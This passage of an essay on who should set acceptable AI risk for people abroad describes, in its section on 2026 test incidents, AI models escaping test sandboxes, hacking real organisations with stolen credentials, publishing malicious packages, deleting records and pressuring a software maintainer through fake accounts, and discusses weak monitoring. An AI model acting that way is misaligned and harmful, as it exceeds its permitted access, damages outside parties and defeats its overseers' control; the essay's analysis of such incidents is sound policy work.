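| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Even with practical safeguards, none fell below 5%.

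This study would count a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody as a catastrophe, so its figures don't mean there is a one-in-five chance of a training run killing everyone. The risks also overlap, so their percentages can't be added together. The experts specialise in AI risk and have no record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have produced lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, partly because they asked about much larger disasters, such as one that kills 800 million people. But even a 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths means 80,000 expected deaths.

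The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it. They considered the general public highly vulnerable to nearly every risk and, at most, moderately responsible. They gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments. Airline passengers and medical patients also face dangers that engineers and regulators are supposed to prevent, but aviation and medicine have enforceable standards and liability rules. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that such mechanisms are "nascent or absent" in AI, leaving vulnerable people with "little recourse".

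The study is good evidence that the public depends on decisions made by others, but not that people abroad are worse off than a developer's compatriots. It did not compare those two groups, and it would put the schoolteacher in Ohio and the schoolteacher in Uruguay in the same category. Also, 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America.

### The tests that got out

In 2026 several companies discovered that AI models had broken into real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. None of the intrusions was close to catastrophic, but they show how people outside a company learn that its models have harmed them.

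The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an environment that was supposed to be isolated (OpenAI, 2026). The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied code packages and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, broke in using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and took the answers from its database.

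Hugging Face's staff caught the intruder themselves and announced the breach before OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. A week later, OpenAI said the models had also used four accounts on four other services. Fortune (2026) reported that details were still coming out piecemeal at the end of July and that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI to publish more.

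OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found three cases of Claude models entering real systems. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

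- One model attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target.
- Another put malicious software on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to get further in.
- A third couldn't reach its assigned target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one of them. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

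The earliest of these intrusions happened in April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. In August it found a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic later said it had notified all the affected parties. Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular, and reportedly took no information. Google confirmed this in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

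These accounts don't establish whether any of the victims was outside the United States. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York. Reuters, in a story listed by the AI Incident Database, reported that OpenAI's models had also compromised a customer of Modal Labs, another New York company, but that customer could be anywhere. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to identify the organisations its models had entered. Location probably didn't affect which organisations the models compromised, because people in any country can install software from a public registry.

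The victims got some help. OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and gave it special access to OpenAI's models for defence. Anthropic helped the organisations it had reached repair the damage. Neither company's July statement mentions compensation, though either may have paid privately.

Everything else depended on the companies' own searches and their reports of what they found. Most of Anthropic's victims would apparently not have known about the intrusions, and so could not have complained, if Anthropic had not looked. In July, Anthropic described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. After a longer investigation, it concluded that its models had behaved recklessly and had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real. It also disclosed that the model that attacked the company with the matching name had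 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this correction, which no outsider could have made.

Foreign governments were in much the same position. On 31 July, Thailand's computer emergency team published *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (ThaiCERT, 2026), a bulletin that passed on what OpenAI had disclosed. It was useful to Thai companies, but it wasn't the notification that the International Law Commission's articles would require from a state that had licensed a dangerous chemical plant.

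It may not even be clear which state should give notice. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test the institute was running. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which reported that the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though no harm resulted. An American company had built the model and the British government was running it, so if the maintainer had lived in Uruguay and suffered serious damage, each country could have said the other was responsible.

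### Must governments already prevent this?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, the legal scholars who wrote *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. If they are right, the protection view's most important promise is already law. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but experts generally agree that the probability is not zero.
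2. According to the precautionary principle, when something might do grave harm and delay might make that harm irreversible, governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before they act.
3. This is a general principle of international law, so it binds states that have never signed a treaty on AI.
4. Human rights law requires states to take active steps to protect life. Together with precaution, this means that they must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

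The argument needs a risk that a sensible government would take seriously, not just a probability above zero, since even crossing a street carries some risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* offers evidence of such a risk, citing a forecasting tournament whose participants gave AI roughly a 3% chance of causing human extinction this century. The second step is also reasonable, although precaution can favour AI as well. If AI is delayed, people will die of diseases it might have cured, and those deaths are irreversible too. But a government that delays AI can still change its mind later, which it could not do after human extinction.

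The third step is more doubtful. In a 1998 dispute about beef from cattle treated with hormones, the appeals body of the World Trade Organization declined to decide whether precaution had become a general principle of law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making it customary law. But the argument may not depend on a separate principle of precaution, since the International Court of Justice already treated precaution as part of due diligence in its climate opinion.

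The step to the right to life has support from the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Both the United States and Uruguay have joined the covenant. In 2018 the committee advised that states must deal with general conditions that threaten life, and must regulate companies on their territory whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the right to life of people abroad. That is close to the schoolteacher's claim. But the committee's advice isn't binding, and the United States has long maintained that the covenant applies only within its own territory. The United States also hasn't accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the committee.

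The American position matters less for extinction than for other dangers. If a system could kill everyone, the United States can't protect the schoolteacher in Ohio from it without also protecting the one in Uruguay. So a duty to Americans alone would require much of what *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* asks for. But a government that considered only Americans might accept a higher risk if Americans received most of the profits. It would also have less reason to worry about a system that could help someone shut down Uruguay's power grid but probably not better-defended American ones.

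Even if every step is sound, a duty to regulate doesn't determine how strict the rules must be. A government could pass a weak law and call it mitigation, and its critics would then have to argue that it should have done more. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden claim only that the duty would provide a basic legal framework, and they acknowledge that no such framework exists today.

Sayapin, in *International Law for a Fragile World*, doubts that existing international law is suited to AI risk. The law depends on identifying a decision and somebody responsible for it, but Sayapin argues that harm from AI often comes from interactions among software, data and institutions that no single person controls. Sayapin would therefore make due diligence a continuous duty to look for risks in advance, with compulsory assessments of high-impact AI systems, and would require states to share information and oversight.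 Because these are proposals to change the law, they are some evidence that current law requires less.

The 2026 intrusions fit this diagnosis only in part. OpenAI and Anthropic traced them to particular models and tests, so somebody identifiable was responsible. But Anthropic needed its own records to do this, and later searched about 481 million transcripts. Uruguay could not have made that search, so if it wanted to accuse the United States of carelessness, it would depend on evidence held by a private American company.

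### Reasons with the evidence removed

Under the protection view, the schoolteacher should also get an explanation of why the risk is acceptable. Anthropic publishes something similar in its *Risk Report* (2026), released in August and covering its models up to 15 July. The company argues that these models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions, partly because they probably lack strong hidden abilities and its safeguards would probably limit the harm from known misbehaviour. It rated the overall risk "low", whereas in February it had said "very low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* pointed out.

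That article's title refers to another disclosure in the report. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For about eleven months, until April 2026, it did not run them on a large body of chats with contractors. The public learned of this gap in its protection some months after it had closed.

A company has an interest in finding its own products safe, so independent review matters. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of the company's safeguards or the models' good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling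 out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their conclusion is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but much less so about later ones. If the schoolteacher is safe because the models aren't capable enough to kill her, that reason will stop applying as they improve. The conclusion is also compatible with the much higher figures in the MIT study, because it covers one company's models on one date, while the MIT study's experts were considering all developers' AI up to 2030.

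Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, though it removed nothing.

METR then got much better access, but the public saw less of what it found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

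Anthropic made the cuts because the information could help other developers move faster, which is a respectable reason. If publishing the evidence would speed up a dangerous race, the schoolteacher might be safer without it, and her claim to an explanation would conflict with her claim to protection. The usual solution is to show the evidence to an inspector the public trusts. METR does some of that work, but it is a private organisation, the companies decide how much it can see, and nobody in Uruguay or Ohio helped to choose it. Unless Congress demands the missing evidence, Americans have no better access to it than anyone else.

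### Brussels has powers and Washington has bills

If companies won't adequately protect or inform people, someone has to make them. Some people outside the US can already rely on a government with power over American developers. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that the European Commission gained this power on 2 August under the EU's AI Act. In the US, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, but none had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (*Transformer*, an AI policy publication, December 2026).

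| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What officials can do, or could do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act | US bill | Evaluate models and block dangerous ones, but without binding federal safety standards |
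| MONITOR Act | US bill | Decide whether a company may release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | US discussion draft | Place government evaluators inside companies, limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others |

The Commission seems ready to use its powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies had disclosed that their models had got out of their test environments. This matters for the protection view because European officials can demand answers from an American company even though European voters have no representatives in Congress and no vote on what the company trains.

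But the Commission has power over these companies because they want to sell in Europe, and a model may be dangerous long before it is ready to sell. OpenAI says that one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research prototype it never intended to release. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption prevents the Commission from regulating such tests, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). The investigations may settle that question. If the lawyers are right, Europe could keep a dangerous product off its market while the company went on using it in California, and Europeans would be no safer from a catastrophe that started there.

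Fines may not deter the companies much either. A developer with a turnover of $50 billion would face a fine of at most $1.5 billion, which it might pay to finish a training run ahead of its competitors. The threat of losing the European market would deter it far more, but only if it expected to earn more there than it would gain by ignoring the Commission.

The American bills could regulate the risk where it arises, because the companies and many of their computers are in the United States. Under the SAFE AI Act, which would go furthest, an evaluator inside the company might notice that a test was connected to the internet before a model used the connection. The MONITOR Act would control releases, so it might miss a model that escaped during testing. Each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, which usually promotes American business, and it isn't clear how much weight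 its officials would give to people abroad. A Uruguayan might be able to rely on the SAFE AI Act's liability rule, depending on its final wording and on the American courts. Most of that bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

AI companies are also trying to influence federal legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic, a version of the FRONTIER Act that was stronger in some respects and weaker in others. He doubts that it was better than no federal law, because it would have overridden so much state law. The three proposals before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

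### A country with little to withhold

Uruguay, which has about 3.5 million people, could pass the same law as Europe, including the power to inspect models and keep them off its market, but a developer could respond by leaving. If the company with a turnover of $50 billion earned the same amount from every person on Earth, about $22 million would come from Uruguay. No company would redesign a training run for that. If the developer left, Uruguayans would lose the product's benefits and still face the same danger.

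Uruguay would do better acting with its neighbours. Brazil has more than 200 million people, and a developer might not want to lose the whole South American market. But the governments would have to agree on their demands and hold to them while companies offered jobs and data centres to whichever gave way first. Even then, they would be relying on access to their market, as the European Commission does, and would have the same difficulty with models that nobody sells.

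The schoolteacher could also act for herself. Foreigners can sue companies in American courts, but federal judges generally require an injury that has happened or is about to happen, and a small chance of a worldwide catastrophe would probably not qualify. She might petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. Unlike the Inter-American Court, it can consider complaints against the United States, though the United States does not regard its recommendations as binding. In 2005 Inuit from Alaska and Canada asked it to find that American greenhouse gas emissions were violating their rights. The following year it declined to process the petition, saying they had not supplied enough information. Someone complaining about an AI system that had not yet harmed anyone, and whose developer kept the evidence secret, could expect at least as much difficulty.

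For now, she mostly depends on protection that others arrange for themselves. If Congress makes the training run safe for Americans, it will be safer for her. If a developer changes its models everywhere to satisfy the European Commission, she will benefit too. But neither Congress nor the Commission has to ask what Uruguayans need. And according to MIT's summary, one country's rules may leave the whole world at risk if other countries don't adopt them.

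The schoolteacher in Ohio can vote, but in December 2026 she had no federal law giving her these protections either. Since both teachers lacked them, a supporter of the inclusion view can't cite the missing laws as evidence that people go unprotected because they have no vote. The Ohio teacher's vote may well bring her better protection in the end, because the legislators writing the three bills need the support of voters like her.

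## Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Suppose Congress forbids any training run that poses an excessive risk to people anywhere in the world, and sets up a regulator to enforce the ban. American law would then give the schoolteacher in Uruguay the main right that the protection view says she has. But the regulator couldn't start work until somebody told it how much risk is excessive. Informed people disagree about that, which is probably the hardest problem for the protection view.

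A supporter of the inclusion view can turn the problem into an argument:

1. A right against excessive risk protects nobody until somebody fixes the limit.
2. Where the limit belongs depends partly on values. People must judge how much the benefits matter, how cautious to be when the probabilities are uncertain, and who may be endangered for whose gain.
3. Reasonable and well-informed people differ about all of this.
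4. So whoever fixes the limit exercises power over the people exposed to the risk.
5. Those people are therefore entitled to a share in fixing it.

Nozick's dilemma doesn't settle who decides how much risk is acceptable, because it classifies decisions as permissible or forbidden only after somebody has set the limit. The first four steps are hard to deny, and most of the dispute is about the fifth.

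### Why informed people disagree

Some of the disagreement is about facts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes a roughly tenfold difference between the estimates of superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, and those of experts in the field for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes AI researchers who put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

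More knowledge might bring these people closer to agreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least worried least. Perhaps they would worry more if they read more, but people who already worry may also be more likely to read about safety.

Agreeing on the probability of disaster wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Suppose everyone accepts that a training run has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that success would quickly lead to much better medicine. A woman with cancer has a 90% chance of dying within five years, which the new medicine would reduce to 50%. If each person considers only her own survival, the run is a very good bet for the woman and a terrible one for a healthy seven-year-old. Both have the facts right, and each could defend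 her answer to the other.

Values can also affect what people count as a danger. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise an influential definition of existential catastrophe that includes any future in which humanity never reaches "technological maturity". By that definition, a billion years of peaceful and fairly shared life without much new technology would belong in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. An official who accepted the definition would see a permanent ban on advanced AI as a catastrophe, while someone who thought people could live well without such technology might see the ban as a precaution that sacrifices little.

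Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction itself. But people who agree that an outcome is terrible can still disagree about how much to sacrifice to make it slightly less likely.

### What a British limit would say about AI

Some regulators publish numerical limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which oversees industrial safety, regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers. For members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society, the limit is 1 in 10,000. The agency considers a risk below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a firm must keep making its plant safer until the next precaution would cost grossly more than it was worth.

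The limit for the public came out of the inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. The inquiry sat for 340 days, and in 1987 its inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended that the regulator publish the level of risk it considered tolerable. The regulator did so the next year, invited comments and issued a revised version in 1992. It reasoned that the public should face no more than a tenth of the risk that workers did, and pointed out that 1 in 10,000 was about the average person's yearly chance of dying on the roads. These considerations are sensible, but they could not have been derived from nuclear physics.

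Australians seem to want AI to meet a much stricter standard. In a University of Queensland survey of 933 Australians (2026), 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. According to the researchers, expert forecasters put the danger from AI at least 4,000 times higher than aviation's, and AI experts put it 30,000 times higher. If both multiples apply to the 150 deaths and the danger falls equally on 8 billion people, the forecasters' estimate implies 600,000 expected deaths a year, an annual risk of about 1 in 13,000 per person. The AI experts' estimate implies 4.5 million, or about 1 in 1,800.

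| Yearly limit for each person | Forecasters' estimate (1 in 13,000) | AI experts' estimate (1 in 1,800) |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for workers, 1 in 1,000 | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| British limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 | Within the limit | Over it |
| British "broadly acceptable" level, 1 in 1 million | Over it | Over it |
| Airline deaths spread over the world, about 1 in 50 million | Over it | Over it |

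So a regulator that used the British limit for the public could let AI development continue or halt it, depending on which experts it believed. A regulator that believed the forecasters would still have to choose between the limit for the public, which AI would meet, and the airline standard, which AI's risk would exceed by a factor of about 4,000.

The British limit is also poorly suited to a worldwide danger. The regulator had in mind people living near a particular industrial site, few of whom face an annual risk of death close to the limit of 1 in 10,000. Applied to all 8 billion people, the limit would permit 800,000 expected deaths a year.

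The same British document has a separate test for accidents that kill many people at once. An accident killing 50 or more is intolerable if it is expected more often than once in 5,000 years. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, as risk analysts often assume, an accident that killed 8 billion people would be tolerable only if it happened less often than once in 800 billion years. The regulator did not intend its test for accidents that large. But at that scale the two tests differ by a factor of 80 million, and somebody has to decide which is closer to what people exposed to AI are owed.

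### Limits that companies write for themselves

AI developers mostly don't state a limit of this kind. They use capability thresholds, which describe abilities a model might have, such as giving real help to a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. If a model crosses a threshold, the company's own policy requires stronger safeguards.

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that these thresholds are used in place of a stated limit on risk, and that developers measure against different baselines. A company might ask how much its model adds to what a would-be poisoner could learn from a library, or to what other companies' models already offer. Measured against other companies' models, each new model may add only a little danger while the total keeps growing.

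*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' policies against ordinary practice in risk management. One policy scored 4% for how it set its risk tolerance. It ruled out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the phrase, promised to bring other risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level, and gave no test for deciding when the risk of a misaligned model was acceptable. The assessors also saw no evidence of public consultation. The developer's excuse was that the science of assessing AI risk was still young. The assessors accepted this, but replied that a company that releases models is already tolerating some level of risk and could at least say what that level is. They wanted a maximum for each kind of danger, ideally stated as a probability and an amount of harm.

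A company that sets its own limits can also change them. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but in February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that critics were citing this decision against the company.

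A serious argument for the change is that if one developer stops and its competitors carry on, less careful people may build the same dangerous systems. But this means accepting some risk now to avoid a possibly greater one later, and the argument depends on how likely the competitors are to behave badly and how much better Anthropic would behave. Even if the schoolteacher agreed with Anthropic on every point, she would still be living under a limit that a company had chosen for her and then changed.

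The British regulator can change its figures too, but it answers to ministers, Parliament and the courts. A government that wanted to raise the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 would have to defend the change to voters who live beside chemical works. The schoolteacher in Ohio would gain a good deal if a similar American body set the limit instead of the companies. So would the schoolteacher in Uruguay, since American officials would not profit from the training run as the company's shareholders do. But she would gain less, because the officials would answer to people who stand to receive most of the benefits, and "the wider interest of society" would probably mean the interest of American society.

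### What people in different countries want

If people everywhere wanted the same limit on risk, it would hardly matter who set it. The best recent evidence on whether they do comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country and quotas for age, gender and education.

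Lundgren and Tallberg showed people pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war, and asked which proposal in each pair they preferred. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave control to governments or technology companies, and operated nationally or internationally. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could work out how much each one changed people's choices.

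Putting safety first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, from roughly 44% to 56%. This was about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The effect was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in Brazil, South Africa and especially India. In China it was also positive but not statistically significant.

People differed more about who should be in charge. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation, Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. So people in the two countries where most of the danger originates did not favour sharing control of it, while people in the other five did. The differences were small, and respondents were not thinking about a particular training run, but this is what one would expect if people like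 shared control better when someone else holds the power.

Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask people how much risk they would accept. Their results suggest that a limit reflecting public opinion would be stricter than the limits companies now choose, but not how much stricter. A poll that Politico published in September 2026 came a little closer to measuring how much risk people would accept. According to Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*, a summary in Russian, between 45% and 51% of people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States wanted to slow AI down to reduce the risks, while between 31% and 40% wanted more powerful models for the good they might do. Both groups are far too large to dismiss as unreasonable.

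The six countries are all rich and Western, and opinion elsewhere may well be more positive. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. People can feel positive about a technology and still want a strict limit on its dangers, as most airline passengers do. But the polls don't show that people in poorer countries would always choose the more cautious limit. Some might accept more risk than Americans would because they have more to gain from cheap medicine and teaching, so a limit that Americans chose could wrong them by being too strict.

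### Does the authority belong to everyone?

Abizadeh's view of political authority, which he first developed in writing about borders, would support the argument's last step. When a state closes its border, it uses force against outsiders, so he thinks it owes both them and its citizens a democratic justification for the rules and has no right to set those rules alone. He also derives each people's self-determination from that of a single global demos, so a people could run its own affairs only within limits that everyone had the authority to set. For AI, a world body might cap the risk that any country could impose on the rest and leave each country free to be stricter.

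The argument about borders doesn't automatically extend to risk, because a company that endangers the schoolteacher isn't ordering her to do anything. But force is involved if someone tries to resist. If she travelled to the data centre and chained herself to the gates, the police would remove her, and they would be right to do so only if the training run was within the risk limit.

Stilz replies that even a worldwide majority must respect core rights. She asks us to suppose that in 1945 the United States had held a vote on annexing its zone of occupied Germany, with German and American votes counting equally. The Americans would have won easily, but their victory would not have made the annexation legitimate.

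The reply works well for freedom of conscience or a people's right to govern itself, because a majority that abolished either would clearly have gone too far. It also works for extreme risks, which no vote could justify. But a core right to protection doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable in the very wide range between extreme and obviously trivial risks.

A defender of the protection view might answer that the view doesn't need to settle the exact limit. Many rights include a number that could have been different. A country may let people vote at 16 or at 18, and cap speed near schools at 20 miles an hour or at 30, without wronging anybody. Lawyers in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas call this *determinatio*, meaning that morality requires some rule and the authorities choose its details. If 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million are both defensible limits, perhaps the schoolteacher has no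 complaint about either.

This is the best answer available, and it has some force. It would be convincing if the range were narrow. But if everyone on Earth faced the maximum risk, a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would mean 800,000 expected deaths a year and a limit of 1 in a million would mean 8,000, which is too large a difference to treat as a detail. Besides, the drivers who want to go faster and the parents who want them to slow down live under the same council, whereas a limit for AI could give one country most of the profits and leave the others with most of the danger. It is hard to believe that the country with the profits is entitled simply to choose the top of the range.

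Stilz doesn't suggest that it may. She wants international bodies to regulate such decisions, and adds that these bodies might need proportionate representation from non-Western states. If their members only had to apply a right whose content was already clear, where they came from would matter much less. Her suggestion makes better sense if the members also have to exercise judgement, and if people from Uruguay might reasonably judge differently from people from Ohio.

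### Does disagreement create a right to take part?

Valentini asks why theorists who would give people a say in settling disputed rights limit that say to the people against whom the state will enforce those rights. Other people's decisions can drastically restrict someone's life without threatening her with a penalty. If those effects count too, the theory becomes another version of the all-affected principle and again implies that suitors should get a vote on whom a woman marries.

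The schoolteacher can avoid that result because she bases her claim to a say on a right, not merely on being affected by the training run. Everyone in the debate agrees that she has a right against excessive risk, and she objects to someone else deciding alone what that right covers. The suitors have no right to marry the woman, so when she refuses them, she isn't settling what any right of theirs covers.

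Valentini's other reply, that people who vote and lose do not keep their autonomy, is harder to answer. She makes a related point with the example of a neighbourhood that holds a referendum on beautifying its streets. One resident could vote but doesn't care about the matter and abstains, and the others choose an expensive scheme. It seems odd to say that she must pay for it simply because she could have voted. In the same way, if a worldwide vote set the limit at 1 in 100, the schoolteacher would not be obliged to accept it just because she was sent a ballot. So the fact that the limit is unsettled doesn't show that the schoolteacher is owed a vote, nor would having one guarantee her a limit she could accept.

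But neither reply shows that Americans may settle the matter alone. If two farmers disagree about the boundary between their farms, neither may put up the fence where he pleases, however honest he is. Each can insist on a surveyor who doesn't work for the other, though neither needs a vote on where the line goes. Disagreement of this kind seems to give people a claim to an impartial judge, which is less than they would get under the inclusion view but more than a conscientious American regulator could provide.

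### Could experts or judges set the limit?

Defenders of the protection view can accept that people exposed to risk have a claim to an impartial judge. Their natural reply to the whole argument is that independent experts or a court should set the limit, which would protect the schoolteacher without giving her a vote. Drug regulators already decide how many patients a medicine may harm before they ban it, and hardly anyone wants a public vote on each medicine.

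The surveyor, however, has a deed that records the boundary, and training that helps to find it. Experts could play the same part with AI only if their training helped them find the acceptable level of risk, and at best it does so only partly. An oncologist can estimate a patient's chance of surviving an operation better than anyone else can, but doesn't know better than the patient whether the operation is worth it. A drug regulator makes that sort of judgement for millions of people, but mostly the same people bear the risks and get the benefits. A patient who disagrees with the regulator can also usually decline the drug, whereas the schoolteacher can't decline a training run.

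Experts may also weigh risks differently from the people they would protect. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs cared less about putting safety ahead of innovation than others did. A committee drawn from this group might set a looser limit than the public would, even if its members were honest.

Philosophers could not supply the missing values on everyone's behalf either. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right. Consulting AI models does not avoid the problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* describes putting a standard survey question to 241 models from 33 developers. But a company's training choices may shape its model's answer, and the company has an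 interest in where the limit on risk is set. The question was also about how large the risk is, not how much risk people should accept.

Judges have more practice at settling disputed standards. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Courts can apply this test to a barge that breaks loose in a harbour, because they can find out what the barge and its cargo were worth. To apply it to extinction, they would have to decide whether to count only the people now alive or also everyone who might have lived later. They have no statute or precedent to settle that choice, which could change the acceptable probability by a factor of a million.

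Valentini recalls a long debate about whether judges should have the last word on questions like this, even within one country. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks it undemocratic for unelected judges to overrule elected representatives. Ronald Dworkin thought it could be democratic if the judges' decisions promoted the equality that justifies democracy. Valentini would judge the arrangement by whether it protects rights, equality and stability better than the alternatives. On her approach, a court might well be the right body to set a limit on AI risk. But unlike citizens, foreigners who dislike the court's rulings can't try to elect a legislature that will change the law or the constitution.

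For this reply to work, defenders of the protection view would therefore have to show that the experts or judges don't owe their positions to the country that gains from the risk, that they have a standard to apply beyond their own tolerance for risk, and that the people exposed could accept where that standard came from. An international regulator might meet all three conditions if governments agreed on its instructions. For example, they could tell it to prohibit any activity that put more than a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death on people in other countries, and leave scientists to judge which training runs stayed within that limit.

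The schoolteacher would have no vote in such a body, and she would not join the American demos. But she helps to choose Uruguay's government, which would have helped to set the acceptable level of risk. She would therefore have a small, indirect share in the power to decide, which she does not need on the protection view.

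## Can people be wronged by having no say even if they are protected?

Suppose Congress does everything the protection view requires. It caps the danger from AI at the level the schoolteacher in Uruguay would have chosen, and an honest regulator enforces the cap. American courts hear complaints from anyone in the world, and a well-funded scheme compensates victims of lesser accidents. She reads the regulator's reasons in Spanish and disagrees with none of them. But Americans run the whole arrangement, and neither she nor her government has any say in it.

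People who hold the protection view think she has no complaint left. Their opponents offer three reasons to think she does: she still depends on the Americans' goodwill, the Americans have made a decision that was partly hers to make, and the arrangement treats her as their inferior. None of these complaints depends on the Americans having decided badly, so a stricter cap wouldn't resolve them.

### Safe for as long as others choose

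The political theorist Sean Gray imagines that the United States is about to pass a law allowing heavy pollution to flow into Canada. Canadians' health would suffer, so they seem to have a claim to be included in the decision. Then the American government drops the law. Because the law no longer affects any Canadian, the claim disappears on many versions of the all-affected principle. But the United States could still pass the law whenever it liked. Gray thinks the Canadians' real complaint all along was that another country could do this to them at will.

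Giving nearly everyone a vote, as Goodin suggests, would include the Canadians too. But Gray includes them because the two countries have unequal power, which seems closer to the reason a worried Canadian would give.

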